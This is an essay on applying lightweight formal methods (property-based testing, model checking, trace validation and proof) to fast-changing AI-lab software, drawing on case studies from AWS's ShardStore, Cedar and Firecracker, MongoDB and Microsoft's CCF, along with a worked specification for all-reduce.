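# Lightweight formal methods and fast-changing machine learning code

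## Lightweight formal methods and the software of an AI laboratory

Lightweight formal methods automatically check software against a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the software must do. The checks can miss errors, but they take far less work than a mathematical proof that the software is correct. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has spent about fifteen years bringing formal methods into ordinary engineering. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai single out the storage system ShardStore as the most notable lightweight case. AI laboratories also run large distributed systems, but their researchers constantly rewrite much of that software, often to try an idea they may drop within weeks, so methods used for cloud storage may not suit it.

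### From unit tests to proof

In a unit test, a programmer picks an input, writes down the right answer and has the computer check that the code returns it. This catches mistakes only in the cases the programmer thought of.

In property-based testing, the programmer replaces single test cases with a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs and checks the property on each. Often the property is that the code gives the same answer as something simpler, such as a reference model, which is a small program that serves as the specification of a complex one. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) used an ordinary hash table as the reference model for ShardStore's on-disk index. They applied the same random operations to both and compared the results after each one. The code can also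 be compared with any other trusted reference, meaning any source of right answers that the code under test did not produce, such as PyTorch's own version of a mathematical function. A conformance check tests that an implementation behaves only as its specification allows.

Random testing covers only the states that the generator happens to reach. A test that reads randomly chosen keys will almost never read one it wrote earlier, so successful reads go nearly untested until somebody biases the generator toward keys already written. In *Racer*, Vu and Tan (2026) studied bugs that random testing of GPU code had missed. One function added its result to memory that nobody had set to zero, a mistake that stays hidden if the memory happens to hold zeros during the test. Another wrote past the end of its output array, which the tests did not check. A third was wrong only when an input exactly equalled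 a threshold.

Concurrent programs are harder to check because a fault may appear only when the steps of different threads interleave in one particular order. Model checking systematically explores the states or interleavings that a design or program can reach, looking for violations of a property. Real code quickly produces too many to explore exhaustively. Even a fairly small end-to-end test of ShardStore had tens of thousands of atomic steps to interleave, so Bornholt and colleagues explored every interleaving only for small critical pieces and sampled at random elsewhere.

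Engineers can also model-check a design before anyone writes the code. TLA+ and P are languages for describing distributed systems in a form that a model checker can explore. TLA+ looks like mathematics, and many AWS engineers struggled with it. P describes a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is closer to how those engineers already thought. Even if the checker finds no errors in the design, the code may not match it.

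Trace validation narrows that gap by checking that the specification permits the behaviour logged when the real code runs. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks structured logs from tests or production against a P specification. Trace validation can't catch a fault that never occurred in a logged run or didn't show up in the logs.

Full proof covers every input. AWS reserves it mostly for security boundaries, such as Cedar, its language for writing access permissions. Proof takes a lot of work. Bornholt and colleagues cite a verified storage system that needed seven lines of proof for every line of implementation. A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification, so it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself.

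### The layers of a laboratory's software

A laboratory trains a large model on thousands of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). The training stack is the software that turns data and a model definition into trained weights, from data loading to kernels and checkpoints. The infrastructure around it resembles that of any cloud company. The list below runs roughly from that infrastructure to researchers' own work.

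- Access control limits which people and programs can read or change the weights, data and code.
- Storage and checkpoints hold the data and, at intervals, a saved copy of the training state from which a run can restart.
- Job scheduling allocates machines to runs and replaces the ones that fail.
- Communication between accelerators moves numbers from chip to chip and combines them; Meta built the library in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.
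- Compilers and kernels carry out the arithmetic, a kernel being a single function, such as a matrix multiplication, that thousands of GPU threads run together.
- The parallel training framework divides one model and its inputs among many chips, for example by giving each copy of the model a share of the examples (data parallelism), by splitting single matrix multiplications (tensor parallelism) or by cutting long sequences into chunks (context parallelism).
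- The data pipeline selects, shuffles and packs text into the batches that the model trains on.
- The training loop runs the model on a batch, computes how each weight should change, updates the weights and repeats.
- Experiment scripts set up a particular run, with its model size, its mixture of data and whatever the researcher wants to try.

A fault in a lower layer can show up several layers above it, or not at all. Many such faults are silent errors, which give wrong results without a crash or warning, often while the training loss still falls.

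### All-reduce: a specification in one line

All-reduce is an operation from the communication layer. In data parallelism each machine works out, from its own share of the examples, how the weights should change. Before anyone updates the weights, every machine needs the sum of all these proposals. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, part of the manual for its communication library NCCL, defines the operation for k machines, each holding an array of N numbers. Every machine must end with the same array, in which

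out[i] = in0[i] + in1[i] + … + in(k−1)[i].

That line is already most of a specification. A property-based test of it might look like this:

```
repeat many times:
    choose a number of machines k and an array length N
    fill k arrays with N random numbers each
    run all_reduce on them
    for every position i:
        exact = sum of the k inputs at i, in higher precision
        check that all k machines hold the same out[i]
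        check that |out[i] - exact| <= tolerance
```

The array length should vary widely. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the library chooses among several algorithms at run time, partly by message size. A test with one fixed length may therefore exercise only one of them.

The first check can test for exact equality, but the second in general can't, because computers round after every addition and the result then depends on the order. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 10³⁰, −10³⁰ and 1. Adding the first two and then the third gives 1. Adding the last two first gives −10³⁰, because the 1 is lost to rounding, and the total is then 0. If three machines each held one of these numbers, a correct all-reduce could return either 0 or 1.

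How wide should the tolerance be? Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, points out that the rounding error of a sum grows with the sizes of its terms, while the sum itself may be tiny because the terms cancel. A fixed percentage of the answer therefore won't do. The classical worst-case bound, applied to a plain sum of k numbers, is

|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (sum of the absolute values), with γ = ku / (1 − ku),

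where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. It is 2⁻²⁴ for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training.

A test with this bound never rejects a correct implementation, but the bound can be too wide to be useful. If 32 machines each contribute the number 1 and do the additions in bfloat16, then ku is 1/8, γ is 1/7, and the tolerance is 32/7, or about 4.6, so the test would pass an all-reduce that had lost the data of four machines. Shi notes that real errors grow more like the square root of k, so a tester can choose a tighter bound and accept a small risk of false alarms.

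Tests of all-reduce can also avoid the problem by using whole-number inputs whose absolute values add up to at most 256. bfloat16 represents every partial sum of such inputs exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The test can then check for exact equality, and it will detect a machine that drops out unless that machine's number was zero. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle in actual training, checking at run time whether the partial sums of a matrix multiplication fit into 32-bit arithmetic without rounding. A sensible test suite would include fractional inputs as well as whole numbers, because only fractional inputs reveal mistakes in the rounding itself.

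Most kernels have no such convenient inputs, and for them the tolerance can hide real mistakes. Vu and Tan describe a normalisation kernel that added a small constant where it should have subtracted it. On typical inputs, the error was smaller than the tolerance a correct kernel needs. Tolerances also tend to loosen over time. Shi reviewed the histories of eleven open-source kernel libraries and estimated about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening.

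Some teams get rid of the tolerance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one fixed order of addition on every kind of hardware, which made training slower. Rhyner and colleagues made the sums exact, so the order didn't matter. For training in a 4-bit format, this added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time per step at their larger input sizes. Another, less obvious drawback of a fixed order is that it becomes part of the specification, so a faster rewrite that adds in a different order counts as a fault.

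### Code change and interface change

An interface is the set of operations and guarantees that one layer offers to the code above it. An interface change alters what that code can request or rely on, whereas a code change alters how the layer does its work. All-reduce has had many code changes and a few interface changes.

The ring algorithm is one way to compute the sum. Each GPU sends a segment of its array to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. Once a segment includes every GPU's numbers, it travels round the ring again, unchanged, until every GPU has a copy. With four GPUs, this takes seven steps. *Snoopie* (2026) mentions that NCCL 2.4 added a second algorithm, in which partial sums travel along trees. NVIDIA's *Operations*, from the manual for the earlier version 2.3.7, already gives the same sum with different letters, so the test above would not have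 needed editing when the tree algorithm was added. AMD ships a separate library for its own chips, and AMD's *Collective Operations* repeats NVIDIA's definition word for word.

*HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for Meta's own MTIA 300 chip that departs further from the original design. NCCL runs an all-reduce as a program on the GPU's compute cores. With HCCL, the host computer prepares a complete plan of the operation and dedicated engines on the chip execute it, which leaves the compute cores free. Code written in PyTorch, the usual Python framework for training, can use HCCL through the framework's standard communication interface.

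The guarantees around the sum have changed more than the sum itself. In the 2.3.7 manual, NVIDIA promised that reordering the machines would not affect the result. That holds for real numbers but not, in general, for rounded ones, and the current definition omits it. NVIDIA also used to warn that if some machines failed to make the call, the others would wait forever. It now warns of undefined behaviour, including crashes and corrupted data, so the documentation would no longer support a test that expected a hang.

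The calls change as well. PyTorch recently gained a newer communication interface, torchcomms, and Meta's engineers had to connect their library to both the old interface and the new one. A test suite for the old interface would need its calls rewritten, but the check on the sum could stay because the intended result is the same.

Sometimes code has no stable interface until an engineer creates one. In a conventional data pipeline, changing the number of machines changes the order in which the model sees its training text. Donaghy and colleagues defined the data as one numbered sequence of text windows that depends only on a random seed and the list of source files. With R machines sharing the work, machine r loads window m exactly when m divided by R leaves remainder r. Changing R affects only which machine loads each window, so a specification of the sequence still holds after any change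 of cluster.

Code changes can also weaken testing when the interface stays the same. Bornholt and colleagues warn that a new internal feature, such as a cache, can create states that the existing tests never reach. The tests still pass, but they cover a shrinking share of the program.

One view is that formal methods belong with long-lived services and stable teams, where a specification stays useful long enough to justify the effort of writing it. Brooker and Desai name the steep learning curve and the need for specialist expertise as the main barriers, and AWS justifies the effort by using the same specification in design, testing and production monitoring. A research team that abandons its code after a month has little time to benefit from such reuse. If the team keeps the code but neglects the specification, the two increasingly disagree, a problem called specification drift, and people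 learn to ignore the failing checks.

The other view is that a component can be modelled while the system is still changing, as long as its interface is stable. ShardStore was young and changing quickly when Bornholt and colleagues began their work on it, and they say they avoided much rework by modelling components whose interfaces had settled. They think that if they had waited for the whole system to settle, they would have been tempted to specify only its outermost interface and would have caught fewer bugs.

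The two views differ most clearly on kernels. A few dozen mathematical operations account for nearly all the computation in a language model, and Vu and Tan describe how engineers rewrite the code for them for each new chip, number format and programming language. On the first view, such code is too short-lived to be worth specifying, while on the second, each rewrite is another use of an existing specification. The views differ little on an experiment script whose purpose changes with every run, since both the code and the intended result change. The parallel training framework is harder to place, because a new way of splitting a model may change the interfaces along with the code, and someone would have to count how often that happens.

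## What Amazon specified, what it cost and how fast the code changed

ShardStore is the best-documented case of a team specifying software while still rewriting it. It is the program that writes data to disk and retrieves it on the storage machines of Amazon S3, Amazon's service for storing customers' files. In 2021 ShardStore held hundreds of petabytes of customer data, and Amazon was still rolling it out.

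### A hash table in place of a merge tree

ShardStore's index records where each piece of data is on the disk. It uses a log-structured merge tree, which collects recent changes in memory, writes them to disk in batches and later merges the batches, a step called compaction. ShardStore never overwrites part of a disk region, so deleting data leaves a hole. A background task called reclamation recovers the space by copying the data still in use to another region and clearing the old one.

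None of this should affect the code that uses the index. That code stores, looks up and deletes entries by key, which a hash table can do in a few lines, so Bornholt and colleagues could use one as the reference model. They ran the same random sequences of operations on the index and the hash table. The sequences include reclamations and reboots, which do nothing to the hash table. If the two return different results after a reclamation, the reclamation has probably lost or damaged an entry. The test replaces the disk with a simulated one in memory, but everything above it is production code. The team ran tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment.

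A long failing sequence is hard to debug, so the testing tool removes operations and shrinks values while the failure persists. It reduced one sequence from 61 operations, with nine crashes and 226 KiB of written data, to six operations, with one crash and two bytes of data.

The team steered the random choices only where it had evidence that this helped. Favouring data sizes close to the size of a disk page helped, because bugs are common around that size, but imitating the mix of requests real customers send made no difference.

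The tests also make the simulated disk fail on purpose, and an exact comparison then no longer works. The hash table has no disk, so it can't be used to tell which half of a failed operation took effect. The team considered tracking every possible outcome, but the number of outcomes grew too quickly. Instead they loosened the comparison so that after a disk failure a lookup may return nothing, but never the wrong data. A looser check can hide real mistakes, as a wide tolerance can in a test of all-reduce, so the team also runs the tests without disk failures.

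### Crashes and interleavings

A crash may legitimately destroy recent changes that were still in memory. To specify what must survive, the team used a feature that ShardStore already had. Each operation that changes data returns an object, and the caller can query it to learn whether the change has safely reached the disk. The check then looks roughly like this:

```
run random operations on the index and the hash table
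crash, losing some of what was still in memory
restart
for every change made before the crash:
    if ShardStore had reported it as safely on disk:
        check that index and hash table agree on that key
```

An implementation could pass this check by never reporting anything as safe. Another check prevents this by requiring that, after a normal shutdown, ShardStore reports every change as safely on disk.

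One bug this exposed would have been very hard to find by hand. ShardStore writes data in chunks, with a short marker at the start and a random identifier at both ends to show that the chunk is complete. In the failing case, the last bytes of a chunk's closing identifier spilled onto a second page of the disk, and a crash lost that page. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk there, and its opening marker happened to match the lost bytes. Reclamation therefore took the broken chunk for a complete one and skipped the new chunk, which was lost even though ShardStore had already reported it as safe. The developer found the bug by running the tests locally before submitting the change for review.

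The team used two model checkers for concurrent code. Loom explores every interleaving of a small piece of code, and Shuttle, which the team wrote, randomly samples interleavings of larger tests. Loom exposed a race between compaction and reclamation. Compaction wrote a new chunk to disk, but reclamation ran before compaction had listed the chunk as in use. Reclamation found no listing and discarded the chunk. Compaction then listed a chunk that no longer existed, and the index entries in it were lost.

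The team found no effective automatic way to check crashes and interleavings together. It also did not test what happens when a disk fills up, because the test couldn't distinguish a space leak from a disk that was simply full.

### Cost and yield

Two formal-methods experts worked on the models and checks full-time for nine months, and a third joined them for three, which makes 21 expert-months. The code base then looked like this:

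| Part of the code base | Lines of Rust | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 44,048 | |
| Unit and integration tests | 19,540 | |
| Reference models | 450 | |
| Functional checks | 4,860 | 5 |
| Crash checks | 2,661 | 5 |
| Interleaving checks | 901 | 6 |

The reference models are about 1 percent of the size of the implementation, and the checks that use them are nearly nineteen times as long as the models. Together the models and checks are 20 percent of the size of the implementation. AWS's *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale* gives the overhead as 13 percent on top of the implementation, but 13 percent is closer to their share of the whole code base, including ordinary tests. Both figures are much smaller than the overheads of three to ten times the implementation that Bornholt and colleagues cite for full verification.

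The checks stopped sixteen issues before they reached production, or one for every 1.3 expert-months of the initial work. That ratio is hard to interpret. Most of the issues could have lost or corrupted data on a machine, but S3 keeps copies on several machines, so the team valued crash safety mainly for avoiding heavy repair work. The checks also keep running on every later version, and developers mentioned other, uncounted bugs the checks had caught on their own machines.

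Two of the sixteen issues were mistakes in the reference models, the 450-line specification itself. In one, the model could assign the same chunk address twice, although other code relied on addresses being unique. The other was the failure that first took 61 operations to reproduce, in which the model was incorrect after a crash during reclamation.

The team also knew of one bug that the checks should have caught and didn't. An engineer had added a cache to one component, and every test made that cache very large, so the tests hardly ever ran the code for fetching data missing from the cache. A later change introduced a bug in that code, which a human reviewer spotted. Once the team made the cache smaller, the existing tests found the bug with no change to the specification. The team now measures which lines the random tests execute, so that it can find code they rarely or never run.

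### How fast was the code changing?

Bornholt and colleagues call ShardStore "fast moving and frequently changing", but give no count of its changes. Newcombe, Rath and other AWS engineers similarly write in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014) that all of Amazon's production services are under constant development, including those released years earlier. Amazon's success with formal methods therefore does not seem to depend on its code staying the same.

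The interfaces changed much less than the code. ShardStore replaced older storage software and had to accept the same requests, so its outermost interface existed before anyone wrote the program. Inside the program, the team concentrated on components whose interfaces had settled. In 2021 it had not finished with the message parsing, request routing or business logic, and it lacked complete models for some administrative operations. A laboratory engineer who writes a faster version of a kernel that PyTorch already provides also has an existing interface to match, but a researcher who invents a new operation does not.

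The experts first wrote the specification models in Alloy and SPIN, two established modelling tools, and in a style of Python designed for verification. After discussing long-term maintenance with the engineers, they switched to Rust, the language of ShardStore itself. They gave up the checking tools built into the modelling languages, but the engineers no longer had to learn a second language. The Rust models also stand in for real components in ordinary unit tests. An engineer who adds a feature often has to update the model to get those tests working, which limits how far the specification drifts from the code.

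Engineers without formal-methods training did some of the upkeep and had last edited 18 percent of the lines in the test harnesses. Three of them had each written more than 100 lines, and four had written new interleaving checks. In slides from a later talk, Bornholt and colleagues put the non-experts' share of the model code at 20 percent and reported that a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks.

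The experts still accounted for most of the code, which could mean that the handover to the engineers was far from complete. It could also mean that the experts' code rarely needed editing. Bornholt and colleagues say that the engineers made almost all the updates to the reference models after the first version. If the same is true of the harnesses, most of the experts' lines needed no edits while ShardStore changed. That would be good evidence for specifying at the interface, but a count of who last touched each line isn't enough to confirm it.

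### Cedar: proof, and the upkeep of test inputs

Amazon has published a better measure of upkeep for Cedar, a language for access permissions. Companies write their rules in Cedar, and its engine uses them to allow or deny each request. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a reference model of 1,673 lines in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Another 5,714 lines contain proofs, including one that a rule forbidding a request always overrides the rules that permit it.

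These proofs cover only the model. AWS ships a separate implementation of 15,693 lines in Rust, and the team compares the two on millions of random rules and requests, much as the ShardStore team compares its index with a hash table. The team decided against shipping code generated from Lean, partly because engineers would find it hard to debug. It also judged that the tools for proving Rust code directly were not yet good enough. So even one of AWS's main examples of proof depends on a conformance check to connect the proof to the product.

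The proofs led the team to four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them. The team found 21 more bugs through random testing, eight of them in the parser and the formatter. Those two parts have no Lean model, so the team tested a simpler property, whether printing a rule and reading it back gives the same rule. When the model and the implementation disagreed, the model was sometimes wrong. For example, it rejected a valid internet address. In another case, the two measured the length of a text in different units. The team decided that measuring text length would confuse users too and dropped the feature.

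Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed, all because of the choice of test inputs. Three bugs needed inputs that the generator almost never produced, three needed malformed inputs of a kind it didn't cover, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the rare inputs sent the validator into an endless loop, which the team discovered only when trying to prove that the validator always finishes.

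Good inputs are hard to produce because a random string is almost never a valid Cedar rule, and a random valid rule usually refers to users and files that don't exist. The team's generator first creates an application, then some data for it, and then rules and requests that fit. Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* that a working draft of the generator took about six months and was about 5,400 lines long, more than three times the length of the Lean model in 2024. Engineers made 152 commits to the generator in the 41 months after its release, and only two of those months had no commits. Many commits followed changes in Cedar, while others adjusted the size of the generated rules.

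This much work is probably unusual for a specification, because Cedar's interface is a whole language. Each new feature changes which rules are valid, so the generator has to change too. All-reduce takes arrays of numbers, so its generator should rarely need changes.

Ng and colleagues tried to automate the work by having a language model restate the validator's rules as 159 logical relations. A tool then derived a new generator from those relations in under a minute. Engineers would maintain the relations instead of the generator, but nobody has measured how much effort that would save.

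### Firecracker: proofs about the shipped code

Firecracker runs customers' programs in isolated virtual machines for services such as AWS Lambda. A program inside one may be hostile, and it communicates with the outside through simulated hardware, such as a network card. Brooker and Desai call this a critical security boundary. The Firecracker team checks parts of it with Kani, a tool that proves properties of Rust code directly, so there is no separate model that could differ from the product's code.

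The Kani project (2023) describes a seven-month collaboration between one of its scientists and a Firecracker engineer. They produced 27 proof harnesses, which the Firecracker team runs on every code change in about 15 minutes. On its open-source blog, AWS reports five bugs in the component that limits each customer's disk and network traffic. The most significant let some customers exceed their limit by up to 0.01 percent. That is a modest yield, but much of the value of a proof at such a boundary lies in the attacks it rules out, which nobody can count.

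A proof covers only the code and properties that someone chose to verify. *CVE-2026-5747*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Firecracker's simulated hardware that might let a customer with administrator rights inside a virtual machine crash Firecracker or run code on the host. The affected versions start at 1.13.0, which suggests that a code change introduced the flaw. It is unclear whether any proof covered that code.

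### Checking designs: TLA+, P and production logs

AWS's longest experience is with design specifications, which engineers keep separate from the code. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2011, and by 2014 seven teams had applied it to ten large systems. The specifications that Newcombe and colleagues list range from 102 to 939 lines.

Tim Rath, who designed how the database DynamoDB copies data between data centres, had already tested the code extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, which took at least 35 steps to reproduce. Another engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug that had been found only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix his team had already reviewed didn't work.

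A TLA+ specification stays valid when engineers rewrite the code without changing the design. When they do change the design, they can try the change in the specification first. Rath did this when he added a way to migrate data between data centres, and the model checker found a subtle bug in his first version.

The drawback of this independence is that nothing connects the specification to the code. Engineers usually ask Newcombe and colleagues how they know the code implements the design, and their answer is "we don't". They also found TLA+ unsuited to systems that remain logically correct but become too slow to be useful. For example, a server pauses briefly, its clients give up waiting and resend their requests, and the extra load slows the server further. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now studies such slowdowns by simulation, sometimes reusing existing TLA+ and P models.

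Newcombe and colleagues say that engineers at every level learned TLA+ in two to three weeks. Brooker and Desai describe engineers struggling with it once its use spread beyond the first teams, so the first users may have been unusually keen. AWS has developed P since 2019, and the S3 team used it to check the redesign that made every read return the latest write. AWS also continued to use TLA+, which Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) says it had applied to dozens of projects over more than ten years.

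Teams that used P kept raising the old objection that AWS ships implementations, not designs. The P project's documentation presents PObserve as the response. PObserve works on the logs a service already writes. A team supplies a parser that turns log lines into events, and PObserve sorts the events by time and passes each P specification the ones that concern it. The specification can therefore stay the same when the team rewrites the service, but the parser may need to change whenever the log format does. Neither the P project nor Brooker and Desai report how many faults PObserve has exposed.

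### Does it speed up development?

AWS engineers also claim that formal methods make development faster. Newcombe and colleagues (2014) wrote that they believed this of TLA+, and Brooker (2024) summed up the benefit as "Faster software, faster". In *Scaling Correctness*, a podcast episode from Antithesis, which sells testing tools, Brooker again argues that early work on correctness speeds up delivery.

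Formal methods have helped Amazon make some of its software faster. Brooker and Desai describe how engineers modelled a protocol in the Aurora database and found a way to cut its network round trips from two to one and a half. Another team proved the correctness of optimised encryption code that raised throughput by up to 94 percent on one of Amazon's processors. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* adds that verified code is often faster than the code it replaces, because the bugs that engineers fix during verification had also been slowing the old code down.

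None of these sources measures whether formal methods made development faster. The nearest thing to a comparison is Rath's judgement that his TLA+ specifications took less time than his informal proofs. But he wrote the proofs first, so he already understood the design well when he started the specifications.

The people making the claim work at AWS, and several of them introduced the methods or built the tools. Newcombe and colleagues report that TLA+ added significant value in all ten systems, but that may be partly because of the problems the teams chose to use it on. None of the accounts covers a comparable team that did not use formal methods, or one that tried them and gave up.

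The claim is still plausible, since a bug that a developer catches before code review takes less work to deal with than one in production. After seeing the results for one component, ShardStore's engineers encouraged the experts to let failing checks block releases. They probably wouldn't have done so if the checks had mostly got in their way. AWS has also kept paying for these methods for some fifteen years. But a company that stores other people's data might pay for reliability alone, even if the checks slowed its engineers down. A research group with short-lived code has less reason to accept slower work for the sake of reliability, so saving time matters more to it than to Amazon. The ShardStore team recorded the 21 expert-months it spent but published no estimate of the debugging time it saved.

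## Keeping specifications and changing code together at MongoDB, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's early TLA+ users admitted that nothing connected their specifications to the code. Engineers at the database company MongoDB had the same problem and tried to solve it in two products at once. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how one attempt failed and the other worked.

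### The MongoDB Server: ten weeks and one matching trace

The MongoDB Server keeps copies of a database on several machines, usually three. One machine, the leader, records every write in a log, which the others copy. Once a majority have copied a write, it counts as committed and the system must never lose it. MongoDB already had a 345-line TLA+ specification of how the machines learn which writes are committed. Two engineers planned to use it for trace validation, merging the machines' logs from existing tests into one sequence. They hoped to extend this to all of MongoDB's specifications and run the checks on every code change.

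They gave up after ten weeks. Adding the logging had taken four weeks, revising the specification three, and writing a script to turn logs into sequences of states another three.

The logging was hard because each server runs many threads at once. A log entry had to record all the relevant variables at a single moment, after a change but before any other machine could react to it, so the logging code had to hold several locks, which keep other threads away from the data. Threads must take these locks in a fixed order or they may block each other forever. The code that makes a machine the leader already held a lock that came later in the order than one the logging code needed. Such problems took about a month to solve.

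The specification was also too simple. It was written to study one part of the design and left out whatever didn't matter there. It treated an election as instantaneous, although two machines can briefly both act as leader. It also had a single election number for the whole group, although machines learn a new number at different times. The engineers added or changed 252 of the 345 lines. The number of states rose from 42,034 to 371,368, and a model-checking run went from two seconds to 14 minutes.

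They worked around other mismatches by avoiding tests that triggered them or by having the script alter the trace to fit the specification. They worried that altering the trace could hide real bugs.

MongoDB had 423 handwritten tests of this part of the server, and the engineers managed to check traces from five of them. One trace passed, although Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, recalls that none ever matched. They also checked one randomised test, which failed at the fourth step and left 2,683 further steps unchecked. The failure came from a real fault in the server, which counted machines towards the majority while they were still copying the database and could still lose what they had copied. The team already knew about this fault and had scheduled a fix.

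The deciding factor was the work needed to check the next specification. It described the server's locks and shared no variables with the first, so the engineers would have had to redo most of the logging and the script. Davis and colleagues concluded that no amount of initial work could make further specifications easy to check in a system of that size.

### Realm Sync: tests from a transcribed algorithm

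The other product, Realm Sync, let mobile apps change data while offline and merged the changes later. Suppose two phones hold the list 1, 2, 3. One changes the third element to 4 while the other deletes the second. Both should end with 1, 4, so the software must apply the first phone's change to the second position instead of the third. Six list operations needed 21 merge rules of this kind, written in about 1,000 lines of C++. MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go while the phones continued to run the C++ version, and the two programs had to merge changes identically.

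An engineer, Max Hirschhorn, translated the C++ rules into TLA+ by hand in two weeks. He then spent two more weeks on a program that turned the model checker's output into unit tests. With three clients each making one change to a three-element list, the program produced 4,913 tests, which covered all 86 branches of the merge code. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 21 percent of the branches, and a random testing tool had covered 92 percent after about eight million runs.

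The C++ code passed every generated test. The model checker had already exposed the one bug by crashing on a case where one client swapped two elements and another moved one. The cause was an infinite recursion that Hirschhorn had copied from the C++ code into the specification, and that extensive random testing had missed. The team left the swap operation out of the new server.

The specification had to include the merge rules themselves. Requiring only that all clients end with the same list would have allowed a program that emptied the list after every conflict. Translating the rules was feasible because the code was a self-contained function with defined inputs and outputs. MongoDB has since discontinued the product, which limited how long the month of work on the specification could be useful.

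### A specification between two layers

MongoDB's later work also generates tests from a specification. *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB* (Schultz and Demirbas, 2025) specifies the protocol for transactions that involve several groups of machines. It also presents a separate model of what the protocol needs from WiredTiger, the storage engine beneath it. MongoDB had developed the protocol in stages, and its interaction with the engine had become complicated.

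The model checker lists every state the storage model can reach, and a tool turns paths through those states into sequences of calls to the real engine. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that two keys and two transactions produce 87,143 tests, which take about 40 minutes to generate and run. Because the tests use only the engine's interface, engineers can rewrite its internals without editing the model. The model covers only part of that interface, though, and MongoDB doesn't mention any bugs the tests have found.

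Davis still thinks trace validation is worthwhile. If he started again, he would resolve each mismatch immediately by fixing either the specification or the code, and he would specify events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. He credits a team at Microsoft with achieving what his own team had attempted.

### Trace validation in continuous integration at Microsoft

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's open-source platform for services such as Azure Confidential Ledger, which keeps tamper-proof records. Its machines agree on the order of transactions using a protocol that began as Raft, a widely used published design. Microsoft has modified the protocol so much that it is now effectively a new, unproven algorithm. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe adding trace validation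 to CCF's continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of each code change. CCF has 63,000 lines of C++, and its developers merge an average of 16 sets of changes a week.

Adding the logging took the CCF team about a day, compared with a month at MongoDB. The team already had a test program that ran the protocol code for several machines one step at a time, with simple stand-ins for the rest of CCF. They gave all the machines one clock and added 15 logging statements, mostly where a machine sends or receives a message or changes its role. Davis and colleagues had suggested testing modules in isolation like this, but hadn't tried it.

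CCF's logs are incomplete. They record how long each machine's list of transactions is but not what it contains, and a lost message leaves no entry at all. The model checker fills the gaps by looking for at least one complete explanation:

```
a trace passes if the specification allows some sequence of steps in which
    each line of the trace matches the next step, and
    messages may disappear between one step and the next
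```

Steps in the code don't always match steps in the specification one to one. When a CCF machine receives a message from a newer election, it updates its election number and handles the message in one step, whereas the specification uses two. The engineers combined the two steps for the comparison and left the original specification unchanged.

Davis says his team knew in 2020 that a checker could infer missing values but feared it would then miss bugs. The concern is reasonable, since a checker with more freedom to fill in missing values can accept more faulty runs as correct. To reduce this risk, Howard and colleagues added as many assertions about the logged values as they could, and the method still found serious bugs.

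They also made the search much faster by having the checker follow one possibility to the end before trying another. This works because a trace passes as soon as the checker finds one explanation for it. For one specification, the change cut the time per trace from about an hour to less than a second.

Trace validation of the first specification took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Much of that time went into improving the model checker and working out whether the code or the specification was wrong. Validating a second specification, which describes what CCF's clients can observe, later took about one engineer-week. CCF's own developers did nearly all of that second validation, with little help from the formal-methods expert.

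This is evidence against MongoDB's conclusion that further specifications will always take a lot of work, but CCF's second specification was also easier. It had 375 lines and two variables, compared with 1,134 lines and 13 variables for the first. Its traces came from ordinary client requests, so CCF needed no new logging.

### Six bugs, and what a mismatch requires

The work exposed six bugs in CCF's protocol, and the team fixed them all before they affected customers. Trace validation led engineers directly to three of them. An exhaustive model-checking run found a fourth after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. Engineers noticed the fifth while comparing the code with the specification, and random simulation of the specification exposed the sixth.

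One of the bugs concerned a number that the leader keeps for each follower, recording how much of the follower's log agrees with its own. In the specification, this number stayed the same when a follower rejected a message, but trace validation showed that it could go down in the code. This difference didn't prove that the code was wrong, so the engineers changed one line of the specification to match the code and simulated it again. The simulation found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the protocol's main guarantees. The engineers turned the sequence into an ordinary test, which confirmed that the real leader could declare transactions committed too early.

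In another bug, a follower could discard transactions that the group had committed. The existing tests had already triggered this bug but passed because their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares every logged step with the specification, so it doesn't depend on programmers putting assertions in the right places.

A third bug arose because the code lacked a check from the original Raft design. The team merged its first fix after it passed all the tests. Several months later, the engineers revised the specification to describe the affected data more accurately, and simulation showed that the fix itself could break the protocol.

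When a trace doesn't match the specification, an engineer has to find out whether the mistake is in the logging, the mapping between log and specification, the specification or the code. The model checker doesn't produce a counterexample, but it shows how far the trace matched. If the specification is wrong, the engineer corrects it and checks it again, because the corrected specification may reveal that the code is unsafe. Exhaustive checking is too slow to run on every change, so CCF's continuous integration mainly uses simulation with a time limit.

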